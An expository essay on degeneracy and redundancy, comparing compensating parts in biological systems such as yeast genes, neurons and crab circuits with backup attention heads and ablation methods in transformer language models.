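# Degeneracy and redundancy: two ways in which different parts can do the same job, in biology and in trained transformers

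## Background: components, outputs and what removing a part shows

Redundancy and degeneracy are two relations in which several parts of a system can do the same job. Redundant parts are identical and interchangeable. Degenerate parts differ in structure and produce the same output in some circumstances, but may produce different outputs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, compares a boat's two engines, which are redundant, with sails and oars, which are degenerate. The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described the distinction for living systems at every scale, after Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999) had proposed ways to quantify both relations in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*. Researchers have since found parts inside language models that also compensate for one another.

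In both fields, the subject comes up when someone removes a part that seems to do a job and the system goes on doing it. For example, a geneticist deletes a gene that seems to serve a behaviour, and the animal still behaves normally. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) disabled the three components that contribute most to one small grammatical task in the language model GPT-2 small. The model's score on the task fell by only 5%, because other components, including some they named backup heads, made up for the loss.

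### What a null result leaves open

Structure here means what a part is made of and how it connects to the rest of the system. Examples are the amino-acid sequence of a protein, or the numerical weights of a network component and its place in the network. The output is the variable an investigator chooses to record. A part's function is its contribution to that variable across the inputs the system receives, so a part can have a function for one output but not for another.

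If removing a part leaves the output intact, that result alone does not show why. The part may have contributed nothing to the output, an identical copy may have taken over its contribution, or a different kind of part may have produced the same output in another way.

*Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019) describes two usual interpretations of a gene knockout that causes no deficit, which are that the gene is nonessential or that other components have compensated. Rathour and Narayanan consider both too simple. The experimenter has recorded only one of many behaviours, and an organism that has adjusted to the loss may preserve that behaviour but not others. The adjustment can itself cause a deficit, so a deficit is not clear evidence of what the missing gene does. Timing also matters, because an animal that lacks a gene from conception adjusts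 as it develops, unlike one that suddenly loses the protein in adulthood. Removing part of a trained network is like the sudden loss, unless someone retrains the network afterwards. Without retraining, the remaining weights stay fixed, so any compensation has to come from what they already compute.

Rathour and Narayanan also describe resonance, the tendency of certain neurons in the hippocampus to respond most strongly to input at a particular frequency. More than one kind of ion channel can produce resonance. If a neuron has enough of two such kinds, it loses resonance only when both are gone.

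Philosophers of causation call situations like this overdetermination or preemption, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these terms to neural networks. On the counterfactual account that goes back to David Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not have occurred without it. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks strike at once. If either rock is removed, the bottle still breaks, so by this test the breaking depends on neither rock. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's gets there. Removing Billy's rock changes nothing, and its ability to break the bottle shows only when Suzy's rock is removed.

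Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already known to matter and look for others that begin to contribute. Overdetermination gives no such starting point, and the number of sets to search grows quickly: 144 components make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller, who counts backup heads as preemption, cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect in a network usually add up, in which case each makes a measurable difference. Researchers can still miss some of them, because they commonly map a network by keeping only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and a part that others largely compensate for can fall below it.

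### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The name for this sum is the residual stream. If z stands for the stream at one token's position, a for the output of an attention layer and m for the output of an MLP layer, then layer l does the following:

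z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Layers affect one another only through the stream, and whatever one layer has added stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between tokens. It gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, extracts information from the tokens with large weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The contributions of the heads in a layer are added together, so a researcher can alter one head without altering the others in that layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer is a small network that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 heads. This report uses "component" to refer to any of these parts.

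After the last layer, an operation called LayerNorm rescales the summed vector to a standard size. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the rescaled vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability.

The difference between two logits is a convenient score for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 short unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that some name comes next, cancels out. Over 100,000 sentences the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability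 averaged 49%, because other words are also possible.

### Ways to remove a component

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that lacks the information it normally carries. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros as the replacement. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing the head removes that constant too. Wang and colleagues also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments.

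Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output on input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is the average and δ(x) is a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation deletes both terms, whereas mean ablation deletes only δ(x). The information left in μ depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template and three unrelated names, so the average still indicates that a name belongs in a given place, but no longer which name appeared twice.

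An average can also be a value that the component never produces. Mueller repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, a point the activity never reaches in normal operation. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the component's actual output on another, randomly chosen input x′, so that μ + δ(x) becomes μ + δ(x′). The result is noisy because it depends on the choice of x′, so researchers average over several draws. The substituted output also carries information from x′ that is wrong for the sentence being tested.

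The choice of ablation method affects how important a part appears to be. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared methods on language and vision models. The method that reduced performance least varied with the model and the setting, while resampling usually reduced it most. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test because mean ablation often failed to separate important groups of heads from unimportant ones. It treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs those heads when they are removed completely.

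Even the line of code where the zeroing takes place can matter. An attention layer stacks the outputs of its heads and then multiplies the stack by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a slice of the result after this multiplication removes a little of every head's output instead of removing a single head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this natural mistake with the correct procedure, zeroing before the multiplication, for 144 heads on a copying task. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. With the correct procedure, the ranking of heads held up well on held-out data, and the top five heads had larger effects than randomly chosen heads or heads from the same layers. However, it remained doubtful whether those heads served the copying task in particular.

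An early way to find out which heads a model needs was to remove them one at a time, which takes one evaluation per head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with BERT, an older language model that also has 144 heads, and found that most heads contributed very little to performance. Such a result shows that the model can do without most heads individually, but not how many of them do nothing and how many do work that another part can take over.

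### Total and direct effect

Researchers can also measure a head without removing it, by using the running sum. If they hold the scaling factor in LayerNorm fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions, one from every component. The head's own term in that sum is its direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit without passing through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, contrast this with the total effect, which is what ablation measures. The total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher alters the head and lets everything after it recompute.

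Take a head that adds 3 units to a score of 6, with the rest of the score coming from other components.

| Source of the score | Intact model | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier and parallel components | 1 | 1 |
| Later components | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 6 | 5 |

The head's direct effect is 3 units, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. The later components' contribution rises from 2 units to 4, which restores 2 of the 3 units lost. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) compute self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here gives −1 − (−3) = 2. In their own example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, and self-repair accounts for the remaining 0.3.

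The 2 restored units might come from a later head that contributed nothing before the ablation. They might also come from an MLP layer that used to subtract 2 units and has stopped, or from LayerNorm, which divides the stream by its size. If ablation makes the stream smaller, this division magnifies every remaining contribution. Only the later head would have taken over the lost work in the ordinary sense.

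Direct effect can also be a misleading measure of a component's importance. A head that only prepares information for later heads has a direct effect near zero, even if the model depends on it heavily. A head can also have a large direct effect that a later component cancels. McGrath and colleagues show this with a toy model whose output is y = x + f, where x is a component that copies the input u, and f is a later component. If f always equals −x, the later component erases the earlier one, and y is zero with or without x. If f is zero while x is intact and equals u once x is removed, the later component repairs the loss, and y is u with or without x. Ablating x leaves y unchanged in either case, so McGrath and colleagues warn against inferring from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

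### Entropy, mutual information and perturbation

The measures that Tononi and colleagues proposed use information theory, which begins with entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities p, then

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

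Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

MI(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Toss a fair coin X and let a second coin Y copy it. Each coin alone has 1 bit, but the pair also has only 1 bit, because it can come up in just two ways. The MI is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, and a look at either coin settles the other. Two coins tossed independently have a joint entropy of 2 bits and an MI of zero. If the copy goes wrong one time in ten, the MI is about 0.53 bits.

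The MI formula gives the same value when X and Y are swapped, so it cannot show which coin copied the other, or rule out that both copied a third, unobserved coin. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, note this limit and explain that the degeneracy measure gets around it by combining MI with systematic perturbation. For the coins, this means replacing one coin's value with a fresh random toss, letting any coin that copies it follow, and computing the MI again.

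| Actual arrangement | MI undisturbed | MI after tossing X afresh | MI after tossing Y afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| X copies Y | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Both copy a hidden coin | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The three arrangements look alike when undisturbed, but the two perturbations distinguish them. Zero or mean ablation could not replace the injected randomness here, because a component held at a constant value has no entropy, so its mutual information with the output is zero whether or not it has any influence. Resample ablation is closer to injecting randomness, because the replacement varies from one draw to the next.

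In a transformer, a later layer cannot affect an earlier one at the same position, but two components can still carry the same information because they draw on a shared source. For example, two heads in the same layer may both read "Mary" from the same earlier token. Their outputs will then carry much the same information, although neither head affects the other. Even if only one of them influences the prediction, the other will still share information with the prediction, so a researcher has to disturb each head separately to find out which one matters.

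## Edelman and Gally's distinction

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) use "degeneracy" to mean the ability of "elements that are structurally different" to "perform the same function or yield ...". They use "redundancy" for identical elements that perform the same function. Degeneracy differs from redundancy in that degenerate elements may perform the same function or different functions depending on the context, while identical elements cannot.

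Two copies of a key are redundant because they open the same door and a change of lock makes both useless. A key and an electronic keypad that open the same door are degenerate. A power cut disables only the keypad, and only the keypad can admit a visitor who has learned the code by telephone. Redundant parts need not be doing the same thing at the same time. One of two identical pumps may run while the other stands idle, but the system would behave exactly the same if they were swapped.

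### From the genetic code to neuronal selection

Physicists call distinct states of a system degenerate if they have the same energy. The physicist George Gamow brought the term into discussions of the genetic code in the 1950s. DNA specifies each amino acid in a protein with a triplet of bases. Four bases make 4³ = 64 triplets, but they specify only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one triplet, and leucine has six. Many mutations that replace a single base therefore leave the protein unchanged.

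Edelman knew a similar pattern from immunology, where his work on the structure of antibodies earned him a share of the 1972 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. The immune system makes many different antibodies before it encounters a particular invader, and the cells whose antibodies happen to bind the invader then multiply. Antibodies with different structures can bind the same target, and one antibody can bind several targets. Edelman later proposed that brains develop in a similar way. According to his theory of neuronal group selection, presented at length in 1987, early development produces many varied groups of neurons, and experience strengthens the groups whose responses prove useful. No group is matched to a signal in advance, so several different groups must be able to respond to each signal.

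*Brain's Best Kept Secret*, a commentary on degeneracy in neuroscience, gives an example from the work of Eve Marder, who studies the neurons that drive rhythmic stomach movements in crustaceans. Two simulated networks with different ion channels and synapses fired in the same pattern. Recordings confirmed that individual animals produce the same rhythm with different circuits.

In 2001 Edelman and Gally listed 22 levels of biological organisation at which they found degeneracy, including the genetic code, the immune system and neural circuits. Degeneracy can explain why a system keeps working after it loses a part only when the alternatives are present in the system together. Two different antibodies can circulate in the same body, for example, and one may bind an invader when the other is missing. But a gene has only one triplet at each position, and an animal has only one of the many circuits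 that could produce its stomach rhythm, so the alternatives are not there to take over.

### Knockouts with little visible effect

Much of the evidence in the 2001 paper comes from experiments in which geneticists disabled a gene. According to Edelman and Gally, up to 30% of such knockouts have little or no visible effect. Their yeast example comes from *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion* (1999), which describes a project in which researchers built 6,925 strains, each lacking one of 2,026 genes. Of the deleted genes, 17% were essential in a rich growth medium. When the researchers grew more than 500 of the strains in parallel, 40% showed a growth defect. Edelman and Gally also mention people who are healthy despite having no albumin, normally the most abundant protein in blood plasma.

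Edelman and Gally attribute results like these to degenerate networks that compensate for the missing part. But any one of these null results could also mean that the gene wasn't needed under the test conditions. Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, tried to find out how often each explanation applies in yeast. They measured the activity of all the other genes, which is a more sensitive test than growth. In 784 of 1,484 deletion strains (53%), no more than three genes changed significantly in activity. Amini and colleagues attributed the lack of response to a paralog, a gene descended by duplication from the same ancestral gene, in 133 of these 784 strains (17%), and to a gene in a parallel pathway in another 97 (12%). They concluded that the genes deleted in the remaining 554 strains (71%)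 matter only under other growth conditions.

The 71% is a remainder, and the strict criteria for the other two groups made it larger. Those criteria also exclude much of what Edelman and Gally mean by degeneracy. Two genes counted as compensating for each other only if deleting either one was harmless, on average, in at least 95% of the other conditions for which data existed. Genes that can replace each other in a rich medium but not under various kinds of stress would fail this test and end up in the 71%, together with genes that are idle in a rich medium. The study shows that complete interchangeability accounts for a minority of silent deletions, but it does not establish what share degeneracy accounts for.

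Idle genes are common. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* traced the flow of carbon through yeast cells and found that growth on glucose did not require 45% of the known metabolic genes. But Hillenmeyer and colleagues, cited in *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*, tested deletion strains under more than a thousand conditions and concluded that 97% of yeast genes are necessary for optimal growth in at least one of them.

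Geneticists disagree about what kind of gene usually does the compensating. The carbon-flow study found that duplicate genes were the most important source of genuine robustness, while rerouting through alternative pathways contributed about 25%. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* instead attributes most of the compensation to unrelated genes and only a small fraction to closely related ones. The carbon-flow study covers only metabolism on one sugar, so both papers could be right about the genes they describe.

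### Removing two genes at once

A double knockout can show that a gene does something. Edelman and Gally give an example from the fruit fly *Drosophila*. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of nerve cells that helps them stick together, and Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell. A fly embryo that lacks only one of them develops an apparently normal nervous system. In an embryo that lacks both, the nerve fibres of the central nervous system do not form their usual pathways.

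Removing fasciclin from an embryo without Abelson kinase affects those pathways, so fasciclin must be able to contribute to them at least when the kinase is absent. The same reasoning applies to the kinase. The experiment does not show whether both contribute in a normal embryo or whether one contributes only when the other is missing.

When the single deletions already do some harm, the double deletion needs a baseline for comparison. Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, measured the fitness W of each strain by its growth relative to normal yeast, so that 1 is normal growth and 0 is none. If two genes act independently, their effects should multiply. Dean and colleagues therefore inferred that two genes share a function when

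W(A) × W(B) > W(AB)

where the left side comes from the two single deletions and W(AB) is the fitness of the strain without either gene. Suppose that deleting gene A reduces fitness to 0.9 and deleting gene B reduces it to 0.8. The expected fitness without both is 0.72. If the double deletion in fact has a fitness of 0.3, the unexpected loss is 0.42 out of a total loss of 0.7. By the index that Dean and colleagues used, the shared function then accounts for 0.42/0.7 = 60% of what the two genes contribute.

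Deleting both genes reduced fitness significantly more than expected in 69 (34%) of 201 pairs of duplicated genes, and was lethal in 49 of those 69. Only two of 90 pairs of unrelated genes showed this effect, about as many as chance would produce. Among the duplicates, the effect was much more common for genes that encode parts of the ribosome, the cell's machinery for making proteins (30 of 36 pairs), than for other genes (39 of 165). Dean and colleagues call all such overlap functional redundancy, even when the two genes have quite different biochemical functions, so their term covers both degeneracy and redundancy as Edelman and Gally define them.

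The result for unrelated genes shows that two arbitrary genes rarely compensate for each other, but the study could easily have missed unrelated genes that do. Dean and colleagues drew those pairs from 2,597 genes without close relatives, which can form about 3.4 million pairs. Even if each gene had exactly one partner able to replace it, 90 random pairs would contain only 0.03 such partnerships on average.

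Knocking out two genes can also cause an unexpected loss when the genes share no function. A cell might survive either a poor energy supply or a leaky membrane but die of the two together, although neither of the genes involved does the other's job. Amini and colleagues note that many such interactions connect seemingly unrelated pathways. They selected gene pairs that had this kind of interaction and low sensitivity to other conditions, and estimated that about 70% of those pairs would be false positives. In the fly, the two proteins have different biochemical activities, and they perform the same function only if "function" is defined broadly, for example as guiding nerve fibres.

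### Planned redundancy and unplanned degeneracy

Edelman and Gally explain why degeneracy is common by contrasting evolution with engineering. An engineer works from a specification, assigns each part a task, eliminates interactions that the task does not need, and adds copies to protect against failure. Natural selection, without any such plan, favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whatever arrangement of parts allows them to do so. Different structures that achieve the same result can therefore accumulate, which makes degeneracy a product of selection.

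Edelman and Gally also consider degeneracy a prerequisite of selection, because selection requires variation. If every change in structure changed the function, most changes would be harmful and soon disappear. When several structures can do the same job, a population can carry a range of them, and some may prove useful when circumstances change. Identical copies don't provide this variation. Degeneracy can be both a product and a prerequisite of selection because the variants that accumulate in one period are available to selection in the next.

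The examples in the 2001 paper show that different structures with the same output are widespread. This would be expected if evolution produces them readily, but it does not show that selection was responsible. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, lists several possible origins. Two copies of a gene may drift apart, or unrelated parts may converge on the same function. Degeneracy may persist because it protects the organism, or it may arise through neutral mutations and become fixed once each of two genes has lost a function the other still provides. Whitacre, who is sympathetic to Edelman and Gally's position, acknowledges that why degeneracy is so common throughout biology is unknown.

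The claim that degeneracy is a prerequisite for natural selection rests more on argument than on observation, because biologists have no evolved organisms without degeneracy to compare with the rest. Selection in its minimal sense requires only inherited differences that affect reproduction. If one of two bacterial strains in a mixture is resistant to an antibiotic, the drug will select that strain whether or not either strain has degenerate parts. The claim is more plausible for long-term adaptation, in which organisms have to acquire new functions without losing the ones they need.

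Computer simulations give this narrower claim some support. Whitacre reports that simulated systems of redundant proteins withstood mutations well but produced few new forms when mutated further. Systems of degenerate proteins with the same total set of functions also withstood mutations, and they gave access to many new forms. Whitacre concludes that degeneracy may be a precondition for the capacity to evolve. This evidence comes from a model with simple rules and concerns the supply of useful variation, so it does not show that selection is impossible without degeneracy.

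The contrast with engineering is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* recommends that engineers build robots from subsystems that work differently but overlap in function, and contrasts this with computer storage that keeps identical copies on several disks. Whitacre finds redundancy in biology too, including extra sets of chromosomes and the many pacemaker cells that generate the heartbeat. Whether a system evolved or was designed therefore doesn't reliably show whether its parts are degenerate or redundant.

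### Where duplicated genes belong

Edelman and Gally's table of 22 levels includes gene duplications and paralogs among its examples of degeneracy, but their definitions do not specify how different two copies must be to count as degenerate rather than redundant. Immediately after a duplication, the two copies are identical, so they are redundant. They become structurally different as soon as one of them mutates, but a single mutation may have no effect on what either copy does.

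Other researchers classify the same genes differently. Amini and colleagues count backup by a paralog as redundancy. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* also separates backup by duplicates from degeneracy, a term it reserves for structurally distinct components. But Whitacre uses a family of related yeast genes as a standard example of degeneracy. Their proteins, called adhesins, normally have separate roles in development but can perform one another's functions when their levels change. Whitacre classifies them by how the proteins behave under different conditions, while the others go by common ancestry.

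Complete redundancy should not last long in evolution. If either copy can do everything, a mutation that destroys one does the organism no harm, so selection will not preserve both. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010) note in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* that theory predicts this instability. Yet Dean and colleagues found that many yeast duplicates still overlapped in function about 100 million years after they arose.

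Partial overlap would explain how duplicate genes survived. *Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention* describes the main ways both copies can persist. They may divide the original functions between them, or one may acquire a new function. In either case each copy has a function of its own, so selection preserves both even if they can still replace each other in some respects. This fits Edelman and Gally's view that evolved systems tend towards degeneracy. Two copies can also persist because the cell benefits from more of the same product, and then selection may keep them nearly identical.

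Parts with similar structure do not always compensate for each other's loss. *PARPAL*, a database of how yeast proteins respond to the loss of their paralogs, distinguishes compensation from dependency. Some paralogs depend on each other because they bind together and work only as a pair, so deleting one impairs the other.

### Similar in some contexts, different in others

In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) define degeneracy more strictly, by how parts behave across contexts. Each part must be able to perform more than one function, depending on its context. Two such parts are degenerate if their functions are similar in some contexts and different in others. Purely redundant parts have the same function in every context. Two parts may also share a single function but be available under different conditions. Whitacre and Bender note that "functional redundancy" often refers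 to such parts, though they also use the term for the overlap between degenerate parts.

| Relation between two parts | In one context | In another context |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Both can do job X | Both can do job Y |
| Degeneracy | Both can do job X | One can do Y, the other Z |
| Functional redundancy of single-function parts | Both can do job X | Only one can do X |

Edelman and Gally's 2001 definition allows degenerate elements to differ in function, while Whitacre and Bender's requires it. Two triplets for leucine are degenerate under the 2001 definition because their bases differ. Under the stricter definition, they would be degenerate only if they also had some effect other than specifying leucine, since they specify it in every context. The stricter definition makes duplicated genes easier to classify, because it depends on whether their functions ever diverge rather than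 how much their sequences differ. It also requires more evidence. Experiments can show that two parts are interchangeable in the contexts tested, but they cannot prove that the parts are redundant, because the parts may differ in an untested context.

Whitacre and Bender use this definition to explain how a system can survive the loss of a part even if none of its spare parts can do the missing job. They call the mechanism networked buffering. For example, a system might have four jobs, W, X, Y and Z, and parts that can each do two of them, one at a time. One part can do W or X, another X or Y, another Y or Z, and another Z or W. The system also has a spare part that can do W or X. It then loses the part that was doing Y.

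| Job | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| W | W/X part | W/X part |
| X | X/Y part | Spare W/X part |
| Y | Y/Z part | X/Y part |
| Z | Z/W part | Z/W part |

The spare cannot do Y, but it can do X, which frees the X/Y part to take over Y. The shortage passes along a chain of partly overlapping parts until it reaches one with spare capacity. In this arrangement, a single spare protects against the loss of any one part. A system with three identical W/X parts and two identical Y/Z parts also has five parts and one spare, but if it loses a Y/Z part, the spare cannot help because no part connects the two groups.

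Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation of genes and proteins. Each gene produced one protein, which could contribute to at most two traits, and the environment set how much of each trait the system needed. In the redundant version, the proteins came in groups that affected exactly the same traits. In the degenerate version, the traits affected by any two proteins overlapped at most partly. They then counted the combinations of disabled genes that each system could survive, and the degenerate systems survived more.

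Whitacre and Bender tested whether chains were responsible by repeating the test but allowing a protein to change its activity only if it shared a function with a disabled gene. The redundant systems did as well as before, but the degenerate systems lost their advantage. They estimate that roughly half of the degenerate systems' robustness had come from proteins with no direct connection to the disabled gene. Disabling one gene could alter the activity of many proteins, mostly by small amounts that would be hard to detect in an experiment.

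The simulation shows that partial overlap can produce this kind of robustness, but the result also depends on the model's rules. Each protein makes small random changes in how it divides its activity between traits and keeps the changes that suit the needs of the whole system. Whitacre and Bender therefore expect networked buffering only where parts respond quickly compared with the disturbances. If the parts could not respond to a shortage elsewhere, they would still overlap, but no chain of replacements would follow.

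## What counts as a different structure and as the same output

Edelman and Gally's definition of degeneracy and Whitacre and Bender's stricter one both depend on when two structures count as different and when two outputs count as the same, but neither definition specifies this. Paclet and Duprat (2026) argue in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, a theoretical paper on the control of movement, that researchers have to settle both questions before calling anything degenerate.

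Structural differences are easy to find. No two groups of motor neurons are identical, and two sets of numerical parameters nearly always differ somewhere. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small share one design, but each starts training from different random weights and ends with different ones. Two heads that do the same job can never be redundant if any difference in weights counts as structural, and can never be degenerate if only the design counts.

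One remedy is to set a threshold. *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness* (Dey and Marchetti, 2025), a paper on communication networks, treats two elements as structurally distinct only if the distance between them exceeds a chosen value δ. It then counts the pairs of distinct elements that can both perform a function with acceptable quality. Suppose three radio links A, B and C can all carry a message. A and B differ by 0.1, and C differs from each of them by 0.6. With δ = 0.05 there are three degenerate pairs, with δ = 0.3 there are two, and with δ = 0.7 there are none. The paper lists several possible distances, including differences in architecture and in network position, and these need not agree. Setting a threshold makes the choice explicit but doesn't justify any particular value.

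Whether two outputs count as the same also depends on what investigators record and how much difference they tolerate. In an example from Paclet and Duprat, two states of the spinal cord bend an elbow by 43° and by 47°. The outputs are the same if investigators record only the size of the movement and tolerate a few degrees of difference, but not if they record when the motor neurons fire. The choice of what to record can also hide a loss. For years, cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, seemed to have no effect on behaviour. Researchers found the deficits in the 1960s, when they began to test each half separately.

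Paclet and Duprat give another example from a simulation by Cattaert and colleagues (2026), in which 12 spinal neurons control an elbow with two opposing muscles. The circuit receives signals from muscle spindles, which respond to a muscle's length and speed, and from tendon organs, which respond to its tension. Without the tendon signals, the model still made smooth movements, though they were slower and smaller, but it never produced the three bursts of muscle activity that normally accompany a fast movement. The circuit therefore doesn't need the tendon signals if the output is defined as a smooth movement, but it does if the output is defined as the three-burst pattern.

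### Five neurons and two verdicts

What we include in a part's structure can change whether parts count as redundant or degenerate, even in a very small system. Paclet and Duprat discuss an example from *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure* (Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, 2024), in which four neurons send input to a fifth. In one version, each input is strong enough to make the fifth neuron fire on its own, and Albantakis and colleagues treat the four inputs as redundant causes. In the other version, the inputs are weaker and unequal, so only certain combinations make the neuron fire. Albantakis and colleagues call those combinations degenerate.

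For example, suppose the fifth neuron fires when its total input is at least 1. In the redundant version, inputs A, B, C and D each have a strength of 1.2. In the degenerate version, their strengths are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Active inputs | Redundant version | Degenerate version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Fires (1.2) | Silent (0.8) |
| A and D | Fires (2.4) | Fires (1.1) |
| B and C | Fires (2.4) | Silent (0.9) |
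| B, C and D | Fires (3.6) | Fires (1.2) |

The input neurons are the same in both versions, and only the strengths of their synapses have changed. If an input's structure includes its synapses, the inputs in the degenerate version are structurally different. If structure means only the cell body, they are identical, and the case is redundant again under the 2001 definition. Paclet and Duprat object that the illustration depends on this choice but includes no discussion of it.

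A change in the fifth neuron can reveal differences between inputs that used to be interchangeable. In the degenerate version, the neuron fires when it receives A with any one of B, C and D, or all three without A. B, C and D are therefore interchangeable, although their strengths differ. If the firing threshold rises to 1.15, A can still make the neuron fire with B or C, but not with D. In the redundant version, raising the threshold affects all the inputs alike. Each can still make the neuron fire alone at 1.15, and none can at 1.25.

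### Structural and functional readings

Under a structural definition, redundancy requires identical parts and degeneracy requires different ones. Paclet and Duprat instead use a functional definition, which ignores what the parts are made of and compares only their effects. Parts are redundant if none does anything the others do not, and degenerate if they share an effect on the output but each also has effects of its own.

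| Two parts that can do the same job | Structural reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Identical parts, same effects in every context | Redundant | Redundant |
| Different parts, same effects in every context | Degenerate | Redundant |
| Different parts, some effects shared and others not | Degenerate | Degenerate |
| Identical parts with different connections, some effects shared and others not | Depends on whether connections count | Degenerate |

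The functional reading avoids the problem that everything in biology differs from everything else, and it fits Whitacre and Bender's definition. But investigators still need the structural description to learn how a part came to have its effects, or whether one physical fault would disable two parts. Two identical pumps, for example, may fail at the same temperature because they contain the same seal. Paclet and Duprat accept that the structural reading is useful for inferences about anatomy.

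Some physiologists use a category between complete interchangeability and complete independence. According to Paclet and Duprat, *Ion Channel Degeneracy, Variability, and Covariation in Neuron and Circuit Resilience* (Goaillard and Marder, 2021) uses the term "functional overlap" for two elements that share a function but each have effects that the other lacks. The paper applies this term to most of the cases that other researchers have called redundant or degenerate. For example, two kinds of ion channel overlap in this way if both can produce resonance but each also affects aspects of a neuron's firing that the other does not. A neuron that makes more of one channel to replace the other may recover its resonance but change in other ways.

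Functional overlap comes in degrees, since two parts may share nearly all their effects or only one. The term also lets a researcher describe what two parts share without deciding whether their structures count as different. Paclet and Duprat use "degeneracy" to mean functional overlap, so they do not treat overlap as a third category.

### A relation between a system, an output and a perturbation

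On the functional reading, observing parts in a single context cannot show whether they are redundant or degenerate, because both kinds produce the same output there. Telling them apart requires changing the conditions and checking whether their outputs still match. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy is a relation between a system described at a certain level of detail, an output, and a perturbation, rather than a property of the system alone.

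Their best evidence comes from the crab *Cancer borealis*, whose stomach contains teeth that chew food. A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion generates the chewing movements, known as the gastric mill rhythm. In each cycle the teeth move forward (protraction) and back (retraction). Researchers can start the rhythm by stimulating a neuron called MCN1, which projects into the ganglion, or by bathing the ganglion in a peptide called CabPK. Both methods produce nearly the same rhythm, but they configure the ganglion's neurons into different circuits, which generate the rhythm through different cellular and synaptic mechanisms.

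In *Perturbation-specific responses by two neural circuits generating similar activity patterns*, Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) exposed both circuits to the hormone CCAP, which has a lasting effect, and to a brief signal from GPR, a sensory neuron that responds to muscle stretch. An earlier version of the study, *Degenerate circuits use distinct mechanisms to respond similarly to the same perturbation*, describes how each phase of the rhythm changed.

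| Condition | Circuit started by MCN1 | Circuit started by CabPK |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Chewing rhythm | Nearly the same rhythm |
| Hormone (CCAP) | Protraction lasts longer | Retraction is shorter and the rhythm speeds up |
| Stretch neuron (GPR), active during retraction | Retraction lasts longer | Retraction lasts longer |

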